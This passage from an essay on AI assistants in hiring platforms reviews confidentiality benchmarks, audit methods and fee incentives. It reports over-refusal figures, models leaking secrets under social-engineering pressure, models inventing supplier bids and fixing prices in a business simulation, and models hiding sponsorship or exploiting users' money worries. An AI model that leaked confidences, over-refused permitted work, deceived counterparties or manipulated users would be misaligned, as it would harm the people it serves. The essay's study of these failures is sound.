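| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% before, 5.6% after | 58.1% before, 62.8% after |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% before, 13.0% after | 51.5% before, 62.5% after |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as sold | 11.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5, as sold | 19.3% | 65.0% |

When Huang and colleagues left out the opponent's guesses and compared replies directly with the list of secrets, the trained Qwen model leaked 22.6 percentage points more. Simply telling a model to be loyal did not reliably reduce leakage. The instruction nearly halved Llama's leakage but barely changed Marin's, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it.

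After training, the models still leaked some secrets, mostly by adding details the question didn't call for. An assistant asked when the carer can start might answer "Saturday" and add that she has to be out of her room by then. The models don't seem to have learned to lie instead. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates at both stages.

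The test covers one reply at a time, so it can't show what happens when an employer keeps asking. The test examples come from the same 42 types of scenario as the training examples. The main results use the same opponent for training and testing, but Qwen and Llama kept more than 80% of their improvement when tested against a different one. A platform could reasonably try this kind of training, as long as it tests the result on its own conversations.

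### One assistant with several users

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, which has a section on keeping secrets when several people share an assistant. The assistant guards sensitive information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. In some versions, unauthorized people claim to have permission, apply pressure or ask the assistant to play a role. The privacy score measures how well the assistant keeps the information from unauthorized people, and the usefulness score measures how well it serves authorized people.

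For five models, Yang and colleagues compared the first and last replies of the same conversations.

| Model | Privacy, first reply | Privacy, last reply | Usefulness, last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6 | 77.8 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.1 | 96.7 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9 | 99.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 61.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets almost perfectly in its first reply, but by the end it had leaked something in 36% of conversations. GPT-5.2 never leaked, but it failed to serve 55% of legitimate requests properly. Newer models show the same two patterns. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness. Privacy usually fell fastest in the first six rounds, so a single-question test will make many models look safer than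 they are.

Yang and colleagues also reran the conversations with only one person talking to the assistant at a time. GPT-5.2 leaked sensitive information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less when alone with the attacker. The sensitive information was in the model's input in both setups. Giving the family a separate chat therefore doesn't protect the carer if the platform still supplies her record to the model that answers them.

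Muses-Bench provides no direct evidence on whether a control outside the model would prevent leaks. Yang and colleagues tested an external gate that removed lower-ranking users' requests before the model received them, but only on conflicting instructions, not on secrets. The gate raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 49.5% to 64.8%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 55.2%, perhaps by chance or because the gate removed context the model needed. The gate was also given the correct ranking of users, but no such ranking exists for a carer and a family.

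All of these tests were set in invented offices, with another model playing the users. Yang and colleagues had people rate 60 of the cases, and the raters mostly found them plausible.

### Must a discreet assistant refuse too much?

Li and Shi argue that leaking and over-refusing trade off against each other, and that no method they tested avoids this trade-off. They tried to improve small models by training them to imitate a larger one that had the seven rules. They repeated the training, added reinforcement learning, combined different rewards and used four times as much data. None of these attempts produced a model that beat their best earlier one on both leaking and over-refusing. One apparent success disappeared when they repeated the test five times.

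On PrincipalBench, Huang and colleagues' training cut over-refusal in Qwen3-4B from 41.7% to 11.1%, while leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%, so a model that starts out badly can improve on both. But one of Li and Shi's own Llama models leaked less than the trained Qwen model, in 6.5% of runs, while over-refusing a little more, in 13.9%. Together, these results roughly fit a trade-off that is real but less severe than Li and Shi's first attempts suggested.

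In Muses-Bench, GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness, so at least one model can do well on both when it has a clear list of who may see what. Bargaining is harder because the assistant has to use a secret without revealing it. A handful of failed attempts on small models seems too little evidence for Li and Shi's claim that the trade-off is structural.

They also cite Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.8 as an industrial-scale example of the same trade-off, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a different one. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and left it out of Opus 4.8. The new model no longer showed the earlier misconduct in a business simulation, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

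In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by Andon Labs, which built the simulation, Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The missing training may not explain the whole gap. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length on the highest setting that it had to keep condensing its memory and lost track of things. At the lower High setting, the gap was much smaller, $7,971 against $5,787. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models.

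Anthropic reported a trade-off between honesty and hard bargaining, but that is little evidence about whether a model keeps secrets or refuses too often. Opus 4.8 was a poor haggler, yet it leaked less in Huang and colleagues' tests than any other model they hadn't trained themselves.

Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty, but this seems difficult, judging by its next models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. By August, Opus 5 had set a record in the simulation while making up bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An assistant that invents a rival supplier to get a discount might also invent a rival candidate to get the carer to accept less. A platform that picks a model for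 its bargaining skill should therefore check how honest the model is with the other side.

On a hiring platform, the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing mainly affects the carer's assistant, which may need to know the lowest pay she would accept in order to advise her. The family's assistant can answer every question as long as the platform never gives it that figure.

### What the benchmarks leave out

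PrincipalBench and LoyalAgent-Bench test an assistant that has one client and faces an outsider. Muses-Bench tests an assistant that colleagues share. None of these benchmarks covers a hiring platform, where one operator runs assistants for both sides and can reach both sides' information through its search software, stored memories and staff.

On a shared platform, the carer's secret may still reach the family by another route even if her assistant resists every trick in PrincipalBench. The benchmarks can help an operator choose a model, but someone has to test the finished product from both sides to find out whether one side's secrets reach the other.

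### Planting false facts

An auditor could open an account for an invented carer and tell her assistant several made-up details in confidence, such as that she learned to cook at a hotel in a village that doesn't exist and that the lowest wage she would accept is 1,837. The auditor could then open an account for an invented family and check what its assistant writes for those details. If the village appears there, it almost certainly came from the carer's side.

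Putting a different fact in each place helps testers find the cause of a leak. They might mention the village in a chat, an invented former employer in a phone call and a made-up hobby in an uploaded document. If one of these details surfaces on the family's side, it suggests which route the leak took.

The invented family should ask for the secret outright, but also for ordinary help, such as a summary of the candidate, a draft offer or advice before a conversation about pay. The questions should continue for at least ten rounds, because assistants tend to protect privacy less well as a conversation goes on. The auditor should test again a few weeks later, since a secret may leak only after the platform has updated its stored memories or trained a model on recent chats. The family should also ask some questions that the assistant ought to answer, such as whether the carer can drive, so that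 a platform can't pass by telling families nothing.

The auditor also needs families whose invented carer never mentioned the planted facts. If their assistants sometimes produce the same detail, an apparent leak may be a lucky guess. An assistant could easily guess that a live-in carer needs a room soon, but it won't guess the village.

Testers should also run the test in the other direction, planting a false ceiling in the family's account and asking questions from the carer's. The platform should match the invented accounts only with each other, so that real families don't waste time on a carer who doesn't exist. In practice, this requires the operator's cooperation.

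The test accounts should also look ordinary. Opus 4.8 easily told simulated sessions from real ones when Anthropic asked it to. Anthropic found that this changed the model's behaviour only modestly, but an audit full of absurd details would risk misleading results.

If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance that the auditor finds no leaks in 300 independent probes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a leak rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. Finding no leaks therefore makes rates above 1% unlikely, at the usual 95% confidence level, but a rate just below 1% is still possible. If 20,000 families a year ask the platform about pay, that rate could mean nearly 200 leaks.

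If no probe produces a leak, the highest plausible leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes. An auditor needs about 3,000 probes without a leak to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

The probes have to be independent. Asking one pair of accounts 300 versions of the same question mostly tests that pair. If the auditor asks 30 pairs ten questions each, and each pair either always leaks or never does, there are only 30 independent results. Even if none of them shows a leak, the true leak rate could be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

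### Changing only the confided wage

Planted facts reveal a leak only if the platform repeats them. They don't show whether a secret has lowered the offer it recommends. To detect that, the auditor can create two versions of the same carer, with the same history, skills, public profile and start date. One confides a reservation wage of 1,500 and the other 1,900. The family's details, including its ceiling of 2,400, are the same in both cases. The auditor asks the family's assistant what to offer in each case and compares the answers.

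If no information passes from one side to the other, the answers should differ only by chance, as noninterference requires. If the assistant recommends less on average for the carer who confided 1,500, her secret has affected the advice, however the advice is worded.

Chat models give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to repeat the test many times. The number of runs needed with each wage is

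*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the recommended offers, which measures how much they vary, and *δ* is the smallest difference in average offers that the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*, at 80%.

With a standard deviation of 150 and a difference of 30, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 22,500 / 900 = 392, so the auditor needs about 390 runs with each wage. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

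| Difference in the monthly offer | Cost to the carer in a year | Runs with each wage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 180 | 1,568 |
| 30 | 360 | 392 |
| 60 | 720 | 98 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 25 |

A difference of 30 is 7.5% of the 400 between the two confided wages, so the test would usually catch an assistant whose recommendation shifted by even that small a share of the gap. Nearly 800 runs shouldn't cost much because software sends the questions.

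Pairing the runs can reduce how many the auditor needs. Some of the variation in offers comes from the job itself, since night shifts in an expensive city pay more than light duties in a small town. If she writes many different jobs and runs each one with both wages, that variation cancels out when she compares the two offers for the same job, though the randomness in the model's own answers remains. She then needs 392 × (1 − *ρ*) pairs, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two offers in a pair. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 196 pairs, which takes half as many runs in total as a test without pairing.

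A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out leakage. Suppose that after 392 unpaired runs with each wage, the average offers differ by 5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to 26, so the carer's secret might still be costing her up to 26 a month. The auditor should decide before the test how large an effect would be acceptable, and pass the platform only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

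### Hints and permitted flows

The family might also get advice like "She won't want to lose this one, so there's no need to rush." This contains no planted fact or number, but it reveals that the carer is in a weak position. A keyword search would miss it, and so would Harness-MU's check for forbidden words and the software search in PrincipalBench. Li and Shi rely on model judges for such cases.

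The auditor could borrow Huang and colleagues' method of having an opponent guess the secret. She gives another model the advice that the family received, without either account's records, and asks it whether the carer had confided 1,500 or 1,900. If nothing leaked, the guesses should be right about half the time. With 400 independent pieces of advice, split equally between the two wages, a score above about 55% would be hard to attribute to luck. The model should guess several times for each piece, and the auditor can take the majority answer. When Huang and colleagues pooled their opponent's guesses from four settings, they recovered 26% to 39% more secrets than from any single setting.

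Some differences between the two versions are legitimate, and the auditor has to keep them out of the comparison. If the family offers 1,700, the carer with a minimum of 1,500 may accept while the one with a minimum of 1,900 refuses. The family is entitled to learn her answer and act on it. The simplest way to exclude such differences is to record the assistant's advice before the carer has replied to any offer. To test later rounds, the auditor can script her replies to be identical in both versions. Her counter-offers need scripting too, because her own assistant may rightly suggest different ones for different minimums.

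The auditor should also check the platform's matching software. If it hides carers who want more than a family will pay, a family with a ceiling of 1,800 would see only the version of the carer with the lower private minimum. Setting the ceiling at 2,400 avoids this because both versions qualify, but the auditor should still check whether the carer's ranking changes with her minimum.

It helps to include a third version of the carer, whose profile openly states that she would accept 1,500. The family's assistant is allowed to use that figure, so its recommended offers should fall. If they don't, the assistant may be ignoring candidates' pay expectations altogether, and finding no difference between the two confidential versions is not evidence that the barrier works.

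If a difference appears, the auditor and operator can look for its source by switching off one component at a time, starting with shared memory and document search, and repeating the test until the difference goes away.

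## Does the platform's income bend its advice?

A platform could keep everything the carer tells it confidential and still give her poor advice on pay, because it may earn nothing unless she takes the job. A percentage fee rises with her wage, but the increase is small compared with the fee from having a deal at all, so the platform has more reason than she does to avoid risking the deal.

### What a success fee rewards

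Suppose the family is ready to hire the carer at 2,100 a month and she is wondering whether to ask for 2,200. If the platform charges a success fee of 10% of first-year pay, it earns 2,520 at the lower wage and 2,640 at the higher one. Asking for more could earn the platform another 120, but it puts the whole 2,520 at risk. The platform gains on average only if her request lowers the chance of a hire by less than about 4.5%, because 2,520 is about 95.5% of 2,640.

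The carer's gain over her minimum of 1,800 would rise from 300 to 400 a month, so asking is worthwhile for her unless it reduces the chance of a hire by more than 25%. If the reduction is between 4.5% and 25%, she should ask, but the platform can expect to earn more if she doesn't.

Suppose she has an 80% chance of being hired if she accepts 2,100 and a 70% chance if she asks for 2,200. Over a year, asking for more raises her expected gain from 2,880 to 3,360 and lowers the platform's expected fee from 2,016 to 1,848.

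More generally, suppose she can expect a wage of *m*, asks for *d* more and has a reservation wage of *r*. The platform gains from the higher request unless the chance of a hire falls by more than a fraction *d* / (*m* + *d*), and she gains unless it falls by more than *d* / (*m* + *d* − *r*). The fee's percentage doesn't appear in either expression, so charging 10% instead of the 20–30% that Jack & Jill says traditional agencies charge doesn't change the conflict.

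The two limits are furthest apart for workers with good alternatives. If the carer would accept as little as 1,000, her limit would be 8.3%, much closer to the platform's. The platform's caution would then suit her better, but only because she would need the job more.

These calculations assume that a refusal ends the negotiation, but the family might repeat its offer of 2,100. The platform may also have another carer to send. If it had an even chance of filling the job with someone else at 2,100, it could tolerate a fall of nearly 9% from the same starting point of 80%. It would also have less reason to care whether this carer got the job.

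This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it. Suppose the platform tests two sets of instructions for carers' assistants, and the bolder set raises wages from 2,100 to 2,200 but loses a tenth of the hires. The carers' average gain rises by 20%, while the platform's fee income falls by 5.7%. A manager who keeps whichever set earns the platform more will drop the one that was better for carers.

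### Other ways to charge

A flat fee for each hire would remove even the extra 120, making the conflict slightly worse. Charging the carer 10% of her pay, where the law allows it, would give her adviser the same incentive as charging the family, because the incentive depends on the amount from which the adviser earns its percentage.

| What the adviser earns | Largest fall in the chance of a hire at which asking for 2,200 still pays the adviser |
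|---|---|
| A flat fee for each hire | None |
| A percentage of first-year pay | 4.5% |
| A percentage of pay above her minimum of 1,800 | 25%, the same as for the carer |
| A percentage of pay above the first offer of 1,900 | 33% |
| A fixed fee whether or not the family hires her | No stake either way |

If the adviser's fee is a percentage of the worker's pay above the minimum she would accept, its interests match hers exactly, but she has a reason to overstate that minimum to reduce the fee. The family's first offer is easier to verify, but an adviser paid for improving on it would be too bold and would sometimes risk a job she would rather keep.

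Subscriptions create a different conflict of interest. An employer that pays by the month may cancel if the platform's candidates bargain too hard. A job seeker who pays by the month stops paying once she finds work, so the platform earns more the longer she looks. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) identifies a conflict of interest whenever a company profits from keeping users engaged and also controls the assistant's training, persona and memory. A job seeker advised to do one more round of interview practice can't easily tell whether the advice is good.

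A platform that sells advertising earns money when people see or click on a vacancy, so it has a reason to recommend the jobs whose employers pay most for promotion. General-purpose assistants have mostly kept advertisements separate from their answers so far. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's replies for some users. An assistant that recommended a job because the employer had paid would end that separation, and the carer would struggle to notice.

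Repeat business may matter more than any of these fees. Suppose the agency pays the platform and places twenty carers a year at 2,100, generating 50,400 in annual fees. Coaching one carer to negotiate 2,200 would add 120. If that coaching has more than a 1 in 420 chance of losing the platform a year of the agency's business, the platform does better without it. Carers have some power as a group because the platform needs candidates. But no single carer can see how the platform advises the others, so poor advice would damage its reputation slowly.

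### How human brokers respond

Estate agents provide a good test of these incentives because they sometimes sell their own homes. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Their data covered 98,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*. An agent there typically kept 1.5% of the sale price. If a client waited and sold a $300,000 house for 3.7% more, the price would rise by $11,100, and the agent would receive about $167 of that.

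Levitt and Syverson found larger gaps where agents had a greater information advantage. Han and Hong (2020) cite an earlier study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas with the same pattern. Patience alone wouldn't explain this pattern, but the gaps might partly reflect agents being more patient than their clients, or owning better houses in ways that the data don't record.

Brokers also seem to steer clients towards deals that pay the broker more. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied about 650,000 listings in eastern Massachusetts. Homes with lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so. Barwick and colleagues attributed this mainly to buyers' agents avoiding those homes, although a buyer would normally want to see them. On a hiring platform, the carer's assistant might similarly not mention a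 family that pays the platform a reduced fee.

Ten more days of viewings take up an estate agent's time, while another round of messages costs an AI platform very little. The platform therefore has less reason than an estate agent to hurry the carer, but it would still lose its fee if the family walked away.

### Will a model follow the operator's interest?

A language model earns no commission, so the operator's income can affect the model's advice only through what the operator does, such as how it trains the model, what instructions it writes and which options it supplies. In several 2026 experiments on the instructions, a sentence or two was often enough to affect the advice.

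In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company. The instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

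Even when a customer had already picked another airline, the models often brought up the sponsored flight, and then hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. A hiring assistant could likewise persuade the carer to accept an offer without saying anything false about it.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* includes the objection that the models were just following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. That's a fair defence of the models, and the experiment doesn't show that any real travel company steers its customers. But that defence is no reassurance to a worker whose adviser takes instructions from a company with an interest in closing the deal.

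Telling a model to put the user first didn't reliably fix the problem. Many models improved when Wu and colleagues told them to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of them with open weights. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, though the figure ranged from 47% to 71% on the same replies depending on which AI judge classified them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The size of the commission therefore had little effect on that old model, at least, so the success-fee calculation is more likely to influence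 the people who write and test the instructions than the model itself.

Maier and colleagues also found an easy defence. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the ten models' rate fell to 1.0%. This works for flights because the model has the prices. The carer has one offer and needs to know how likely the family is to refuse a counter-offer, which a price table can't show. She could ask for the case for and against making one, but the assistant might still exaggerate the risk.

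For someone in the carer's position, the most worrying results come from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions, including some about employment. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then instructed it to get the customer to choose the other. In some messages the customer mentioned a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," and in matched messages the customer stated the opposite.

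Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option. With the instruction, nine open models did so in 54.1% of replies, up from 13.9% without it, and the Gemini models did so in at least 86.5%. Twelve models also used customers' distress or money worries as an argument. In the open models, the instruction raised the rate of such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for other customers. In one example, an assistant cited a customer's tight finances as a reason to take a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund.

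If the carer tells her assistant that she must leave her room by Saturday, the assistant could use that deadline to press her to accept 1,900. Even a perfect information barrier wouldn't prevent this, because the family never has to learn about the deadline.

Developers can apparently prevent much of this. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, however the instruction was worded. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies under a plain instruction, but it was less likely to exploit customers' money worries than to make the equivalent argument to financially comfortable customers. Jiang and colleagues didn't test Claude models. They also used invented customers who each sent one message, so the results show what assistants write rather than how many people would follow the advice.

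An operator may be able to bias an assistant's advice without naming an option to favor. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how eight models reviewed ambiguous safety warnings at a manufacturer. Adding a paragraph that told them to maximize profitability, while still surfacing serious risks, made them dismiss the warnings 6.8 percentage points more often. Recommendations to alert the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three models barely changed. An instruction to increase placements might similarly make an assistant less likely to ask why the family's last carer left.

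Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. All eight refused a direct request to exceed a limit on risky investments, but two broke that limit more than 90% of the time when given only a target for returns. The study also includes wage-setting tasks in which a goal of cutting labour costs conflicts with the minimum wage. A platform that tests only whether its assistant refuses improper requests could miss what the assistant does to meet a hiring target.

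Experiments in which researchers instruct a model don't show what companies tell their models to do, but there is a little evidence from products in use. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that the assistant persuaded anyone, because people who already planned to buy more may have been more likely to use it.

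### Does disclosure cure the conflict?

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that an assistant with a conflict of interest should disclose it, remove it or refuse the service. Disclosure costs a platform the least, because the platform can keep both the customer and the fee.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether disclosure weakens an AI assistant's influence on people choosing an e-book to keep. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% when they used an assistant instructed to promote those books. With the assistant, the share was still 55.5% when the researchers warned people in advance and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored".

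That 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. The study gives little reason to think they will be enough. Choosing a book is a minor decision, though, and people might take more notice of a warning about their wages.

Research on human advisers raises the possibility that disclosing a conflict of interest makes advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when nobody disclosed their incentive and $24 when the experimenters did. People discounted the advice more heavily after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher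 suggestions, and their estimates rose from about $17 to $18.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest exaggerated to offset the discount they expected clients to apply to their advice, and felt freer to do so because they had warned them. That sense of moral licence may not carry over to software. But a platform that adds a disclosure notice and then tunes its assistant to restore the lost income could produce the same result.

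Later experiments qualified this finding. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted a conflicted adviser less after disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Someone using an assistant alone at home may therefore feel less pressure, though a carer whose agency is waiting for an answer may still feel a lot.

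Disclosure can also work by discouraging advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. A platform sets its own fees, so having to publish them might lead it to choose fees that are easier to defend, even if few job seekers read the notice.

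The best reply to the sceptics is that disclosure helps people who can get a second opinion. If the carer learns that her assistant's operator earns 2,520 only if she accepts the offer, she can show it to an adviser with no stake in it. General-purpose chatbots have made such second opinions inexpensive. But she needs time to get one before Saturday, and the other adviser needs to know what live-in carers earn locally.

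In *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew their clients could consult someone else. Even so, a second opinion that the carer can get seems more useful to her than a longer notice.

### Changing who pays

A legal duty of loyalty would require the platform to resist its incentives but wouldn't remove them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports an objection by Khan and Pozen (2019), who think a for-profit platform can't reconcile such a duty to its users with its duty to shareholders. They also fear that calling platforms fiduciaries may mainly help to fend off deeper reforms. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that companies in health care and finance already manage both duties. But regulators also oversee those companies, so it seems safer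 to change the platform's funding as well as impose the duty.

The simplest change is to charge employers a fixed amount per vacancy, whether or not they hire. If one vacancy in three led to a hire, a charge of 840 would raise as much as a success fee of 2,520. The platform would no longer have an immediate reason to hurry the carer into a deal. But employers would pay for failed searches, which is presumably why many prefer success fees. The platform would still want employers' repeat business, and it would have less reason to make its assistants work well.

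Funding the worker's advice separately would address the problem of repeat business more directly. Part of each vacancy charge could go into a fund that pays another company a fixed amount for every worker it advises. The worker would need to choose that company herself. If the platform chose it, the adviser would depend on the platform to renew its contract, so a carer's hard bargaining could again lead to lost business.

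A union could run the worker's assistant. It deals with the same employers year after year, so it would give the carer some of the agency's bargaining experience and ability to hold out. But a union's interests aren't identical to hers, and it might advise her to refuse 1,900 to protect the going rate for other carers, even though she needs a room this week. It would also have to decide whether to help non-members, and many live-in carers have no union to join.

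A public body could serve everyone and would have no fee to protect. But if its managers judged the assistant by how many people it placed, that target would create the same incentive as a success fee. The experiments with Ling and colleagues' models are a warning about what an assistant might do to meet such a target. A migrant carer may also hesitate to discuss her visa with an assistant run by the state, so the law would need to keep the body firmly separate from the immigration authorities.

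None of the experiments on AI assistants varied who owned or paid for the assistant, so the case for these remedies depends on reasoning about incentives and on how human brokers behave. The most promising arrangement for the carer is probably an assistant that she chooses, whose provider receives a fixed fee from a fund that all employers pay into. A union could be one of the providers. The fee should be the same whether she accepts 1,900, gets 2,200 or turns the job down.

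## Should the assistant be neutral or help the weaker party more?

Even with no stake in the deal, the platform still has to decide what its assistants should aim for when the family can wait a month and the carer needs a room by Saturday. It could give both sides equally good advocates, act as a neutral go-between, stay neutral but enforce some minimum protections, or do more for the weaker side. The choice is mostly a moral one, but some arithmetic helps show that helping both sides equally doesn't necessarily make the bargain equal.

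### What an equal split preserves

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal between two people. Applied to pay, the Nash bargaining solution is the wage *m* that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains:

(*m* − *r*)(*c* − *m*)

Here *r* is the carer's reservation wage and *c* is the employer's ceiling. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: it leaves no joint gain unclaimed, treats two people in identical positions alike, gives the same answer whatever scale each person uses to measure gains, and keeps its answer when options it didn't pick are removed. If each side values every unit of money equally, the product of their gains is largest halfway between the two limits, at (*r* + *c*) / 2. The logarithmic formula with equal weights gave the same result.

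With a reservation wage of 1,800 and a ceiling of 2,400, the equal split is 2,100. If the carer's alternatives get worse and she would accept 1,500, the equal split falls to 1,950, even though her skills, the work and the family's budget have not changed.

| Carer's best alternative | Reservation wage | Equal split | Gain to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1,800 | 2,100 | 300 |
| Worse | 1,500 | 1,950 | 450 |
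| Another family offers 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 200 |

By Nash's measure, the carer with worse alternatives gains more from the deal, 450 a month instead of 300. This is correct but rather uncomfortable, because the more desperate she is, the more any job improves her life, and the less she has to earn for both sides to gain equally.

Fear of losing the job lowers her wage further. If her benefit grows with the square root of her gain, so that each extra unit of pay matters less to her than the one before, she gets a third of the range under the Nash solution instead of half. With a reservation wage of 1,500, that is 1,800 a month.

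One could say that this is just how bargaining works. The family didn't cause her difficulties, and at 1,950 she is still much better off than without the job. Her alternatives may also reflect the value of her work. If other families offer her only 1,500 because she has no experience of dementia, it isn't obviously unfair for this family to pay her less too.

That defence fails if her alternatives are poor because her visa names one sponsor or her room is available only until Saturday. The family gets the same care either way and pays 150 less only because it can. It is worse if the other side damaged her alternatives, for instance if the agency kept her passport. Unequal alternatives aren't always unjust, but a platform can't call the equal split fair without knowing why they are unequal, and it usually won't know.

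### Two equal advocates

The argument for equal advocacy has three premises:

1. Each side is entitled to an adviser who is wholly on its side.
2. If the two advisers are equally good, neither side has an unfair advantage.
3. A wage that informed adults agree on without an unfair advantage is theirs to choose.

The platform should therefore provide two equally capable assistants and take no view on the wage.

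The best feature of giving both sides equal assistants is that nobody has to decide who deserves more. The carer and the family both get candid advice. This may still help the carer more than the family, because the family's agency already knows how to negotiate. Suppose that without advice she would have settled a third of the way from 1,500 to 2,400 a month. If having an assistant on each side brings her up to halfway, she earns 150 a month more.

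The first premise is attractive, but one operator writing both assistants' instructions can't fully satisfy it. The argument fails at the second premise, because equally good advisers can remove a difference in skill but can't enable the carer to wait another month. Somebody also has to check that the advisers are equally good.

A loyal adviser should tell a desperate client to be careful. Suppose the family offers 1,900 and the carer is considering asking for 2,100. If her reservation wage is 1,800, asking is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of a hire by more than two-thirds. If it is 1,500, the limit is only a third, because she has more to lose. Good advice therefore lets her weak position lower her wage, and an assistant that ignored that position would be putting her job at risk.

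The third premise is mostly right, but it needs an exception for terms that nobody should have to accept, and equal advocacy cannot provide one.

### A neutral go-between

The platform could offer one mediator instead of two advocates. A mediator is useful because both sides confide things they wouldn't tell each other, but they will do that only if they believe the mediator has no preferred result. So the mediator should help them find an agreement both accept, and leave the terms to them.

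Mediators have argued about this for more than forty years. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, wrote about disputes over dams, power stations and water supplies. He thought mediators should answer for whether an agreement was fair and stable, how it affected people outside the room and what precedent it set. A weak party may sign only because it must "accept a small gain or wind up with nothing at all". Susskind wanted mediators to build up such a party's ability to negotiate if necessary. He thought they should probably refuse the case if power was so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement was unlikely.

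Stulberg (1981) replied to Susskind in the same volume of the journal with *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*. He argued that mediators get their influence from being neutral and would lose it if they pursued an outcome of their own. One of Susskind's examples was a congressman who had mediated a dispute over a water treatment plant after publicly taking a position on it. Stulberg asked why anyone would tell such a mediator which compromises they could accept. He also asked who had authorized mediators to decide what was right, and called the idea an invitation to "philosopher-kings".

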